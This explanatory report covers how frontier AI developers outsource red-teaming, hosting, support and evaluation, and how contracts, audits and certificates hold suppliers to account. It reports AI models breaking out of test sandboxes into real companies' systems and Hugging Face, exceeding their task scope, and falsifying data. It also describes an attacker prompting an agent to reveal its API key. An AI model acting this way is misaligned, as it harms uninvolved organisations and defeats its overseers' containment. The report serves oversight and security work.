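# How frontier AI developers outsource security, testing and deployment work, and how that work is kept accountable

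## Which work is outsourced, and to whom

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They use outside firms to test models, label training data, provide data centres and underlying software, and answer customers. Any outside firm that does work for a developer, or provides it with a service or product, is a supplier. A supplier's own supplier, such as a company that rents servers to a testing firm, is known in procurement as a fourth party and has no contract with the developer. Some of the people who work on a developer's systems are contract workers, who are engaged by a supplier.

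The harm a supplier could do depends on what it can access. The most valuable asset is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a usable copy can run the model without the developer's consent. Most outsiders never hold a copy. They send text over the network to computers that run the model, and identify themselves with an API key, a secret string that lets its holder use the model or another service. Someone who steals a key can use the model until the developer cancels the key, but does not have the weights.

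Developers also put classifiers around their models. These are separate, usually smaller models that read inputs and outputs and block or flag prohibited content, such as help with a cyberattack. Some outside testers get reduced-safeguard access, with some or all of the classifiers switched off, to find out what the model could do without them. They are supposed to work in a sandbox, a computing environment with no connection to any system outside the test. That separation failed in May 2026, when models from four developers broke into real companies' systems during tests run by one supplier, the security firm Irregular. Irregular later confirmed that all four cases came from the same issue, Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*.

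### The supplier network

Much of the public information about these suppliers comes from data-protection disclosures. A business that buys access to a model usually signs a data-processing agreement, and the developer publishes a list of subprocessors, the outside firms that may handle the customer's data. OpenAI's list of 9 July 2026 has 19 firms, with a purpose and location for each. Anthropic's list has 20, according to a copy captured on 21 July by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

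Six firms are on both lists: Cloudflare, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the support-software firm Intercom and the login firm WorkOS. A serious failure at any of them could affect two competing developers at once, which risk managers call concentration risk. Google rents computers to OpenAI and Anthropic while its Gemini models compete with theirs. A supplier can also expand to more countries without any new name on the list. Microsoft's processing locations covered 16 countries in the version that took effect in April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and 23 by July 2026.

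Firms that work with the models but don't handle customers' data fall outside these lists, so the evidence for them is patchier and comes mostly from the press and the suppliers' own announcements. Dina (2026), in *Schwartz*, reported that the firm Alice does red-teaming for Anthropic, Google and the Canadian developer Cohere, which means it deliberately tries to make their models fail or cause harm to find weaknesses. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh firm, attacks leading models before their release, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Some suppliers become publicly known only after something goes wrong. Robinson (2026), in a secondary account written with AI assistance, described how OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw in Artifactory, third-party software inside OpenAI's own test environment, to reach the internet. Irregular was not involved in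 that incident.

| Function | Documented suppliers, and whom they serve | What they can reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security testing and red-teaming | Irregular (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta); Alice (Anthropic, Google, Cohere); Gray Swan (clients unnamed) | Unreleased models (Gray Swan, Irregular); models with safeguards off (Irregular) | Constantin; Dina; Semafor |
| Human feedback and data labelling | No labelling firm on OpenAI's or Anthropic's subprocessor list | Training data and model answers; unreleased models where workers rate a model still in training | OpenAI; ConductAtlas |
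| Cloud hosting and rented data centres | Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle (OpenAI); Google Cloud, AWS, Microsoft (Anthropic) | Customer data; the machines on which the weights run | OpenAI; ConductAtlas |
| Sale and integration through partners | AWS, through its Bedrock service (OpenAI); Palantir's federal cloud (Anthropic's Claude for Government) | Customer data; in some arrangements, the machines that hold the weights | The Next Web (2026); ConductAtlas |
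| Customer support, analytics and identity checks | TaskUs, Accenture (OpenAI); Intercom (both); Twilio, Persona, Yoti (Anthropic) | Support cases, samples of flagged content, usage and identity data | OpenAI; ConductAtlas |
| Underlying software | Artifactory, Snowflake (OpenAI); Sentry (Anthropic) | Internal test networks (Artifactory); customer data (Snowflake, Sentry) | Robinson; OpenAI; ConductAtlas |

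The third column is partly inference. The lists give a purpose for each firm, such as "cloud infrastructure", which usually makes clear what access the firm has, but the limits on that access are harder to establish from outside. For example, a computer needs a model's weights to run the model, so a cloud host has them on its machines in some form. Whether the host's staff could read or copy them depends on encryption and access controls.

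When developers describe limits on outside firms' access, those limits are self-reported. OpenAI says that support firms see only what a customer chooses to share in a support case. It says that moderation firms receive only samples of content its models have already flagged, and keep them only for the length of the review. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub page, updated on 23 July 2026, that outside evaluators work through its API, with settings that prevent content from being stored if the test is eligible for them, while its internal evaluations stay on its own infrastructure. Outside evaluators working this way receive the model's answers but not its weights.

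Large parts of the network have no public register. The subprocessor lists leave out the companies that test unreleased models and the firms that collect human feedback (ratings, conversations and corrections from people, which developers use to train or test a model). The lists aren't meant to cover these firms, so a firm's absence is no sign that the developer has hidden it. But a customer who reads the lists closely learns who handles its support tickets and little about who works on the next model. This gap matters for human feedback, for example, because a failure on Anthropic's feedback platforms was among those that came to light in 2026.

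Fourth parties, the suppliers' own suppliers, are mostly undisclosed too. Anthropic requires suppliers to apply standards equivalent to its Vendor Code of Conduct across their own supply chains (a flow-down clause), but this written requirement doesn't identify the fourth parties. Even for customer data, there may be more than one list to check. OpenAI keeps a separate list for its advertising tools, dated 12 June 2026.

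### One release, from training to customer

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, in early September 2026. Here is where outside firms touched it, or very probably did.

1. During training, a developer needs computers and, for most models, people to rate answers. OpenAI's July list has six firms under cloud infrastructure, but it covers customer data only, so it does not settle where OpenAI trained Astra or who supplied the raters.

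2. Before release, outsiders attacked the model. OpenAI, in Astra's system card (the technical document a developer publishes with a model), and OpenAI again in its safety overview, refer to "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing". A jailbreak is a prompt or trick that gets a model past its safeguards. Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) gives Astra as an example of the models that have run in Irregular's test environment.

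3. Outside evaluators examined how the model behaves. The analyst firm's note Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* picks out two of them, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Apollo Research. UK AISI found that in a minority of cases Astra still went beyond the scope of its task, meaning the systems and actions the test permitted, even when the instructions spelled that scope out. Some of those actions were simulated supply-chain attacks. Apollo Research recorded a much lower rate of falsified data than for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

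4. The first users were a limited set of organisations. The Next Web reported that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days, and that Astra's cyber capability had caused OpenAI to delay the release earlier in the year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page, claims state-of-the-art performance in cybersecurity, which gives some idea of what those first organisations got.

5. From launch, developers of other software could reach Astra through OpenAI's own API or through AWS Bedrock, a service on which Amazon sells access to models from several companies. A customer on Bedrock deals with Amazon, and OpenAI's own controls are one step further away.

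6. Each request then passes through several suppliers. For OpenAI's business products, Cloudflare carries traffic, one of the cloud firms may run the model, Okta handles logins and Snowflake stores data, except for API customers whose agreements rule out retention. OpenAI last updated its list two months before Astra came out, so this is a picture of the products that now carry the model and may miss later changes.

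7. If OpenAI's models flag a conversation, samples of it may go to Cinder, which runs a moderation platform, and to contract workers at TaskUs in the Philippines or at Accenture. A customer who asks for help may reach TaskUs or Accenture as well, or deal with OpenAI through software from Intercom or Salesforce.

The first of these steps is the worst documented and the last two are the best. Roughly, the more damage a leak at a step could do, the less well documented that step is. Copying a support ticket exposes one customer's data, while copying weights during training gives someone the model, possibly before the developer has finished building its safeguards.

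### Contractors, evaluators and government institutes

Outside testers all tend to go under the name of "third parties", and the phrase covers relations that differ a good deal.

A paid contractor does a defined job on terms the developer sets. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) have hired one such contractor, Irregular, according to Holmes in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models*. An independent evaluator also tests models by agreement with the developer, but it should be free to choose its own questions and publish unwelcome findings. Common examples are METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Apollo Research, a public-benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit). A government institute, such as UK AISI or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), answers to a state and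 does not depend on developers' fees.

Real organisations can fit more than one of these types. Anthropic says that it may fund third-party evaluations, so an evaluator can take a developer's money and still intend to be independent. Legal form does not settle whether an evaluator is independent either. That depends mostly on the contract terms: who pays, who chooses the tests, who may publish, and whether the developer can edit the results first. Anthropic's Transparency Hub groups UK AISI, CAISI and METR as "independent organizations", which is fair but does not answer those questions.

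An outside tester is not necessarily independent. A firm that depends on four developers for its revenue has a reason to keep them happy, and a buyer of AI systems should read its findings with that in mind, however competent the firm is. Talk about the market blurs this distinction. Sundeep Bhimireddy, head of AI at the startup Von, told CNBC that companies do not want to grade their own work and so need independent tests from outside suppliers, according to *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3.

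The difference between testing organised by a developer and testing by a government institute mattered when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 earlier in 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not run the tests it needed to check that the model's final safeguards worked. OpenAI said that external red-teaming campaigns it had organised confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. That may well be true, but UK AISI could not confirm it, and Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word.

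A government institute's status does not give it a right of access either. Robinson notes that the US executive order of June 2026 on frontier models set up a voluntary early-access scheme and expressly did not authorise mandatory approval before release.

### Irregular

Irregular, the supplier at the centre of the 2026 failures, is a small company with offices in Israel and the United States. Dan Lahav, a former AI researcher at IBM, and Omer Nevo, formerly of Google, founded it in 2023 as Pattern Labs. Lahav is chief executive and Nevo is chief technology officer. In August 2026, Antena 3 reported that it had about 35 staff, citing the database PitchBook. Nevo put the number at 50 in the Globes interview the following month.

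Irregular's main product is a platform for controlled simulations. The company's own announcement, *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, describes tests of whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack and how well the model itself withstands attack. Robinson lists cyber-range evaluations, which are hacking tests inside a simulated network, among its services. In capture-the-flag, a common exercise of this type, the model has to find a hidden piece of information. Some of the work requires deep access to models. *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (Globes, 2026) reported that Irregular's staff use models that are still in development, and Semafor found that developers switch off safeguards for some of its tests to measure raw capability.

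Irregular also vets models' cyber capabilities with the UK government. Besides testing, it wrote a white paper with Anthropic on confidential inference, a way of running models that aims to keep data and weights hidden even from the operator of the machine, and worked with the research institute RAND on a study of how to prevent the theft of weights. Nevo told Globes that Irregular also helps train the developers' models to make them safer. People who know how models fail are well placed to help fix them, but this means Irregular can end up testing a model it helped to improve.

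It is unclear which developers are Irregular's clients and when they became clients. Nevo said in September 2026 that Google and OpenAI "have become our clients". But a year earlier, Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Irregular on its fundraising, had named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as users of Irregular's services. Irregular's own announcement had also pointed to citations of its evaluations in OpenAI's system cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. Perhaps Nevo meant that looser arrangements had turned into larger contracts. Robinson adds Meta to the list of clients.

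Irregular announced $80 million in funding in September 2025, in a round led by the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, at a reported valuation of $450 million. A year later, after all four developers had disclosed break-ins, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported that the company was raising money at more than three times that valuation, in a round led by Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital. The round was not final on 23 September. Nevo says that the company has lost no clients over the incidents and that its relations with them have grown closer. He would be likely to say so in any case, but the investors' interest gives his account some support. The contracts are unpublished, and Robinson found nothing in public reporting on how Irregular and the developers had divided responsibility or liability.

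## Deciding what to hand over and to how many firms

For each function, a developer can do the work itself, buy it from a firm, or ask a non-profit or a government institute to do it. The last option is realistic only for testing. For hosting, support and software, the developer has to choose between the first two, because non-profits don't run data centres large enough for frontier models and government institutes don't answer customers' support requests.

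Developers can take any of the three routes for testing, but they do most of it themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran them, and found that 68% were internal. There were few outside evaluators, and several developers used the same ones. System cards cover only what a developer chooses to disclose, so the true split could be different.

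### The case for outsourcing and the case against

The usual reason for bringing in an outside tester is independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside auditors would end reliance on companies "grading their own homework", which it says has a poor record in other industries. It also calls for auditors with deep expertise in evaluation, security and governance, and suggests consortia where no single organisation has all of it. Several of its authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that do this kind of testing, so they have a stake in whether developers use outside testers.

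Developers make a similar case. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that the consultancy Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic, with access close to an employee's. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that such evaluators can "identify blind spots". There is some evidence for this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about.

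The argument that outside firms can provide capacity at short notice is weaker, at least for specialised testing. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, then sent investigators to OpenAI's offices for six days. The help came quickly, but Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, which suggests that little of it is available to hire today.

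The first argument against outsourcing is that the developer sees less of the work and gives up some control over it. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) argues that when a developer switches off a model's safeguards for a test at an outside firm, "the only thing containing the model is the vendor's network configuration". The article also objects that the firm whose configuration failed has "no disclosure obligations to anyone it damaged". A developer that outsources a test still keeps the responsibility, and Anthropic accepts that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility" whoever evaluates them.

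Outsourcing also means that more people hold something worth stealing. METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker had searched the web for hastily built sites that might expose API keys, found one of METR's systems, and prompted an AI agent there to reveal its key. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits that a developer had given METR for free. METR says it didn't notice partly because its evaluations normally use very large amounts of text. The damage was limited because the attacker reached only publicly available models. The theft of a key to an unreleased model with its safeguards off would be much more serious.

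None of this shows that in-house work is safer. A developer, a paid firm and a government institute have all failed to contain a model. The Hugging Face break-in began in OpenAI's own test environment, and The Next Web reports that UK AISI, a government institute, disclosed 19 unsanctioned actions on the public internet by models in its hacking tests. It's impossible to say which of the three is the most careful without knowing how many tests each ran.

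### Who pays the evaluator

Frontier developers mostly choose their own evaluators, and often pay them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate securities the banks wanted to sell. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so agencies had a reason to be generous, and investors relied on ratings that understated the risk.

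The comparison is useful but inexact, because a bank needed the rating to sell its product, while a developer in the United States can generally release a model without any evaluator's approval. The pressure on an AI evaluator comes more from its hope of repeat business and its need for access.

The evaluator METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. In an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, its founder, writing as elizabethbarnes, said that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI labs, within limits, and was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR now refuses all donations from employees of frontier developers. Even so, it still uses large amounts of free model access, and The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety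 evaluation* that critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Even an evaluator that charges no fees needs developers to give it access. METR is unusually frank about this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. None of the four companies had a right to approve the report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, and could remove non-public details about itself. METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected its judgement calls, including which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither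 solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour is a reason to believe it, but readers can't know what a less dependent evaluator would have published.

Apollo Research takes the opposite view of fees and generally asks clients to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It started with philanthropic money, including a grant of $2,178,700 recommended by Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. When it became a public-benefit corporation in January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) said that a non-profit would struggle to meet growing demand. It took on investors and reserved board seats for directors independent of both the company and its funders.

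| Evaluator | Where the money comes from | What it refuses | What it can publish | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid firms (Irregular, Accenture) | Clients' fees; venture capital (Irregular) | Depends on contracts, mostly unpublished | Depends on contracts; no common standard for embedded evaluators' reports | The Next Web; Straits Times; Anthropic |
| METR | Donations, including from UK AISI; a small European AI Office contract; free model access from developers | Payment from AI companies; donations from frontier developers' employees | Its 2026 risk report without company approval, but only the non-public facts that companies cleared | METR |
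| Apollo Research | Clients' fees; investors; some philanthropy | Pay that depends on results; side grants or investments from clients; work that would misrepresent its research | Research with sensitive details removed | Apollo Research |
| Government institutes (UK AISI, CAISI) | The state | No developers' fees to refuse, but no general right of access either | Findings within access terms that are rarely public | Brundage and colleagues |

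Refusing to tie an evaluator's pay to its results removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves others. According to The Straits Times, a public letter signed by more than 100 AI researchers in September 2026 asked that evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers. Accenture handles support and moderation work for OpenAI, so it might not qualify to evaluate OpenAI under that standard. Apollo Research sells tools for monitoring AI agents, and its priority customers include companies at the frontier of agent development. If it sold these tools to a developer whose models it tests, the same objection would apply.

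A developer can also influence its assessors through contract terms, not only through money. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases OpenAI can approve the individual assessors and choose which staff they talk to. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses.) Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was pleased with the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that its team of six, who will spend four months inside OpenAI, can publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work.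 This term is useful because readers will at least be able to learn what the team could not examine.

Kalkar and colleagues propose taking the choice of evaluator away from developers. The law would require companies to pay into a common fund, and a separate administrator would pick a qualified evaluator for each job and pay it for completed stages of work. The evaluator would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. Similarly, American drug companies already pay fees that fund the regulator's review of their products.

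Anthropic agrees in part. It pays Accenture directly for now, but says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. However, most of the institutions in the proposal don't exist yet, and a voluntary fund would last only as long as the companies wanted it to. Kalkar and colleagues also come largely from organisations that evaluate AI and might one day be paid from such a fund.

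### One shared supplier or several

A developer also has to decide how many firms to use and whether to share them with competitors. After Irregular's failure affected several of its clients, The Next Web described the firm as a "single point of failure" and argued that "the concentration is the risk, not the misconfiguration".

Concentration can raise the chance that a failure affects every developer at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three developers each test models in a separate environment, and each environment has an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the three developers instead share one environment with the same 10% chance of failing, the chance that all of them are affected is 10%.

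| Illustration: developers affected in a year | Three separate environments | One shared environment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 90% |
| Exactly one | 24.3% | 0% |
| Exactly two | 2.7% | 0% |
| All three | 0.1% | 10% |
| Expected number affected | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The expected number of developers affected is the same whether they share a firm or use separate ones, so The Next Web's claim goes too far. Sharing makes a year without any failure more likely, but it also makes a failure that affects all three developers a hundred times more likely. Concentration therefore matters when three failures at once are worse than three in different years, as they often are. A customer who keeps a second developer's model as a backup may lose confidence in both, and a thief who breaks into one testing firm may get access to several unreleased models.

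Separate environments are also rarely as independent as the illustration assumes. Two testing firms may rent servers from the same cloud company or run the same flawed software, in which case the chance of a joint failure is between 0.1% and 10%.

A good argument for the shared specialist is that it may be better at the job. If its environment failed 2% of the time instead of 10%, the expected number of developers affected would fall from 0.3 to 0.06. But the chance of all three failing together would still be 2%, twenty times higher than with separate environments. The specialist would have to fail no more than 0.1% of the time to match separate environments on that measure. Whether to share therefore depends on whether a developer cares more about reducing the total number of failures or about avoiding a year in which all three fail.

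A specialist can also fix a fault for every client at once, though the fault exposes them all until then. Semafor, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that Irregular made such a fix by cutting off internet access for all the models it tests. Three developers with separate environments would each have had to find the fault themselves or hear about it from a competitor.

Using a second supplier for the same function makes a leak more likely but a loss of service less likely. If two firms each have an independent 10% chance of leaking a secret, giving it to both instead of one raises the chance of a leak from 10% to 19%. If each has an independent 10% chance of being unavailable, the chance of losing both is only 1%. A second supplier therefore makes more sense for a service that must keep running, such as customer support, than for work that involves a closely guarded model.

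Another reason to use more than one firm for evaluation is that different testers find different things. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once and that its deal with Accenture is not exclusive. But Accenture will work for other developers too, so each developer could have a varied set of evaluators while the industry as a whole still depended on the same few.

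### When to keep a function in-house

For most functions, four questions are enough to decide whether to outsource the work and to how many firms. Kalkar and colleagues use the first two, among others, to decide when an AI system needs an independent check, and these two questions also work for outsourcing.

1. How severe would the harm be if someone at the supplier, or someone who broke into it, misused the access?
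2. Could the developer reverse the harm? It can cancel a stolen API key within minutes, but it can't recall a copied set of weights.
3. Can the developer check the work while it is going on, and not only read a report afterwards?
4. Could another firm, or the developer's own staff, take over within a time the developer can tolerate?

If the harm would be severe and irreversible, the developer should keep the function in-house unless it can watch the work as it happens. If the harm would be modest but nobody else could take over, the developer can outsource the work and keep enough staff and documentation to take it back.

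Customer support is easy to hand over because it needs only narrow access, the developer can review a sample of replies, and other firms offer the same service. Human feedback is harder to judge because it depends on whether the model has been released. Rating a released model's answers is much like support work, but rating an unreleased model's answers shows the outside firm something the developer can't make secret again.

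Hacking tests with the safeguards off do badly on the first two questions, because a break-in at an uninvolved company can be serious and no one can fully undo it. The developer can split this work by running the test environment itself, where its own staff see the network traffic, and bringing in outside specialists to design the tests and attack the model. Charnock and colleagues similarly point out that a developer can give evaluators deeper access when they work on site, under stronger physical security. The outside specialists would still need freedom to report what they find, or the developer would in effect be evaluating itself.

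Most developers have to rent some computing capacity from cloud hosts, because few can afford to build all they need. But the weights fail the test on severity and reversibility, and moving a frontier model to another data centre is slow. A developer that rents should at least make sure that it, and not the host, controls the keys that decrypt the weights.

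## Contracts, certificates and audits of suppliers

A developer controls outsourced work mainly through its contract with the supplier. The developer can also ask the supplier for a certificate from an independent auditor, or audit the supplier directly.

*Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known American guidance on supplier risk. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as SP 800-161 and last updated it in November 2024. It builds security into purchasing, which the trade publication Inside Cybersecurity describes as a cycle in which the buyer identifies a need, sets requirements, assesses possible suppliers against them, signs a contract, and keeps checking for changes that would alter the assessment. NIST also offers a questionnaire for deciding what the assessment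 should cover. When a developer buys hacking tests, a requirement such as "no route from the test network to the internet" therefore belongs in the request for bids, while the developer can still choose another firm.

### The clauses

OpenAI publishes some of its terms, so readers can compare recommended clauses with real ones. Its *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) apply to firms that provide it with goods, services or software. The stricter *Professional services security measures* (2026) apply to firms that do professional work for OpenAI or on its behalf, sometimes inside its customers' systems. The main agreements that these terms attach to are not public.

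| Clause | OpenAI's general terms, June 2025 | OpenAI's professional-services terms, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network limits | Block all traffic that is not on a list of permitted flows | The same, with regular reviews of the list |
| Staff screening | Identity and background checks; no staff in sanctioned countries or war zones | Also a seven-year criminal records search, and a full staff list 15 days before work starts |
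| Logging | Tie each privileged action to a named person | Tie it to a named person or approved service account; keep security logs for a year |
| Flow-down | Subcontractors must accept equally strict terms | Also OpenAI's written approval before a subcontractor gets access |
| Audit rights | Review of records and facilities until a year after the contract ends | The same, plus a duty to report any gaps and agree a plan to fix them |
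| Incident notice | Within 48 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Evidence | Logs on request | Logs on request; preserve all relevant evidence |
| Liability | Some clean-up costs, if the supplier broke these terms | Reasonable clean-up costs of any security incident |
| Exit | Return or delete data, apart from backups | Delete confidential data after seven years, unless agreed otherwise |

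A scope clause limits a supplier to the systems and actions that the developer has approved. These clauses often fail because their wording leaves something out. In a July 2026 test, UK AISI told the models which simulated networks they could attack and named some systems that were off limits, but according to OpenAI (2026), it didn't explain how they could use the open internet. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) cover confidentiality and publication but not scope or isolation. After the break-ins, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope, isolation, monitoring and conditions for stopping a test. Anthropic has set its own rules for test partners.

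Staff screening keeps out impostors and people with a known criminal history, but it does little about an honest employee who makes a mistake or one whom a thief recruits later. OpenAI's professional-services terms also bar people on an OpenAI job from doing similar work for another AI developer at the same time without OpenAI's written approval. The supplier can still serve other developers with different teams. Both sets of terms allow one business day to cut off a departing worker's access, so someone dismissed on a Friday might keep a login until Monday.

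Logs let an investigator work out who did what, unless the supplier has already deleted them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which routine deletion destroyed the records an investigation needed. In a hacking test, the actor is usually a model, so a testing contract should require logs of the model's commands and network connections as well as the staff's actions.

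A flow-down clause is meant to stop a supplier from passing the work to a laxer firm. In guidance reproduced by the Secure Controls Framework, NIST advises buyers to write rules on physical and network access into their contracts and require the main contractor to impose them on relevant subcontractors. These clauses are hard to enforce because the developer can put pressure only on its own supplier, not on the subcontractor. Under the general terms, OpenAI learns the names of critical sub-suppliers only if it asks.

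Audit rights let the developer check that the supplier does what it promised, and EU law requires them in some banking contracts. OpenAI must give suppliers reasonable notice of an audit, which gives them time to fix problems first. Its published audit rights cover records and facilities but do not expressly include testing a live system.

A deadline for reporting incidents stops a supplier from withholding bad news. But the deadline runs only from when the supplier becomes aware of the problem, so a firm that monitors badly may never have to report anything. P-SSCRM's *G.3 Manage suppliers*, part of a framework for software supply chains, addresses this by requiring vendors to monitor for leaks of information as well as report them. The duty to report also depends on how the contract defines an incident. OpenAI's general terms define it as harm to OpenAI's data on the systems of the supplier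 or its subprocessors, which might not cover a model that leaves a test and breaks into an unrelated company's website. A testing contract should treat any action outside the test's scope as an incident, whoever it harms.

Clauses on sharing evidence matter because the supplier and the developer each hold part of the record, and confidentiality terms can make it harder to combine them. In the excerpts that OpenAI published, the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract are confidential. The professional-services terms forbid a supplier from telling regulators or other third parties about an incident involving OpenAI's systems or confidential data unless OpenAI or the law requires it to. Terms like these could prevent a testing firm from warning a company whose systems a model had just broken into. The affected parties did receive notice after Irregular's incident, but a contract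 should give the supplier an explicit right to warn victims.

Liability clauses give a supplier a financial reason to be careful. OpenAI's terms cover costs typical of a data leak, such as customer notices, call centres and credit monitoring, up to a cap set in the unpublished agreement. They don't cover the losses of an outside company that a model attacks. Neither set of terms requires insurance, though the main agreements may.

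Making the supplier pay for all losses would not work well either. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors have far less capital than developers and may refuse to work on the riskiest systems if their liability is out of proportion to their fees. Some insurers are also moving to exclude AI-related harm from their policies. A testing firm with 50 employees probably couldn't pay for a very large loss, even if it had promised to.

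An exit clause keeps a supplier from holding data or access after the work ends. The seven-year retention period in OpenAI's professional-services terms preserves evidence for later disputes but also leaves confidential data with a former supplier for years. Neither set of terms obliges a supplier to help move the work to another firm, which is what a developer would most need from an exit clause after a sudden failure.

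### What the certificates cover

OpenAI requires suppliers to have an independent auditor review their controls every year against a recognised standard, such as SOC 2 Type II or ISO/IEC 27001.

SOC 2 is a report, not a certificate, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company can add other subjects, such as availability and privacy. A Type I report assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date. A Type II report also assesses whether they worked over a period, usually between three months and a year. The accountant judges this largely from samples. The company writes the description of the system that the accountant examines, and it can leave its own suppliers' controls out of the report.

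ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for information security management systems. To certify a company, an auditor confirms that it has a working process for identifying risks, choosing controls and correcting failures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks, and applies only to the part of the business that the company submitted for certification. OpenAI's certificate, for example, covers a list of named products, including its API.

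ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. It covers matters such as who is responsible for an AI system, how the company assesses its risks, and how the system might affect people. A certified company can still have a dangerous model, because the auditor examines how the company manages its AI and does not certify the model.

### Could a certificate show that a test network was sealed?

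Irregular meant to isolate its capture-the-flag tests from the internet, and told the models they had no access to it. OpenAI reported that a misconfiguration left the connection open. Suppose a testing firm in this position had a SOC 2 Type II report covering 2025 and a valid ISO 27001 certificate, and a client wanted to know in May 2026 whether the network for the client's own test was isolated from the internet. The client could find out from these documents only if four conditions were met.

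1. The test network was within their scope. The firm might have put forward only its office systems and the platform that holds client data.

2. The auditor looked at outbound traffic. Much security work is about keeping intruders out. OpenAI requires suppliers of online services to commission a yearly penetration test, in which specialists try to break in. It covers the service, the internet-facing systems and the corporate network, so the specialists could complete it without ever trying to get out of a sandbox.

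3. The auditor examined this particular network. If the firm had 200 test networks, one of them faulty, and the auditor sampled 25 at random, the chance of including the faulty one was 25 in 200, or 12.5%. If all 200 came from the same faulty template, any sample would include the fault. But the auditor would still have to try the connection and not just read the firm's description of it.

4. Nothing had changed since. The report's period ended in December 2025, and the firm might have built the network in May.

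So the client could not rely on the certificate to establish whether the sandbox was cut off from outside networks. A certificate is some evidence that the firm is generally careful, but for a single network a direct check is better and takes much less work. Just before the test, a program inside the sandbox tries to reach an outside address, and the test goes ahead only if the attempt fails.

A stricter contract would not have settled the question either, because OpenAI's general terms already required suppliers to block any network traffic not on a permitted list. Those terms probably applied to Irregular, since OpenAI's contract excerpts also call outside assessors "Supplier", but this is unconfirmed. If they did apply, the open connection broke an existing rule, and nobody had checked compliance with it.

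### How deep an audit should go

An audit can go much deeper than a certificate, but it costs more. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They designed the levels for audits of developers, but a developer could also apply them to audits of its suppliers. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Access | Evidence | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
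|---|---|---|---|---|
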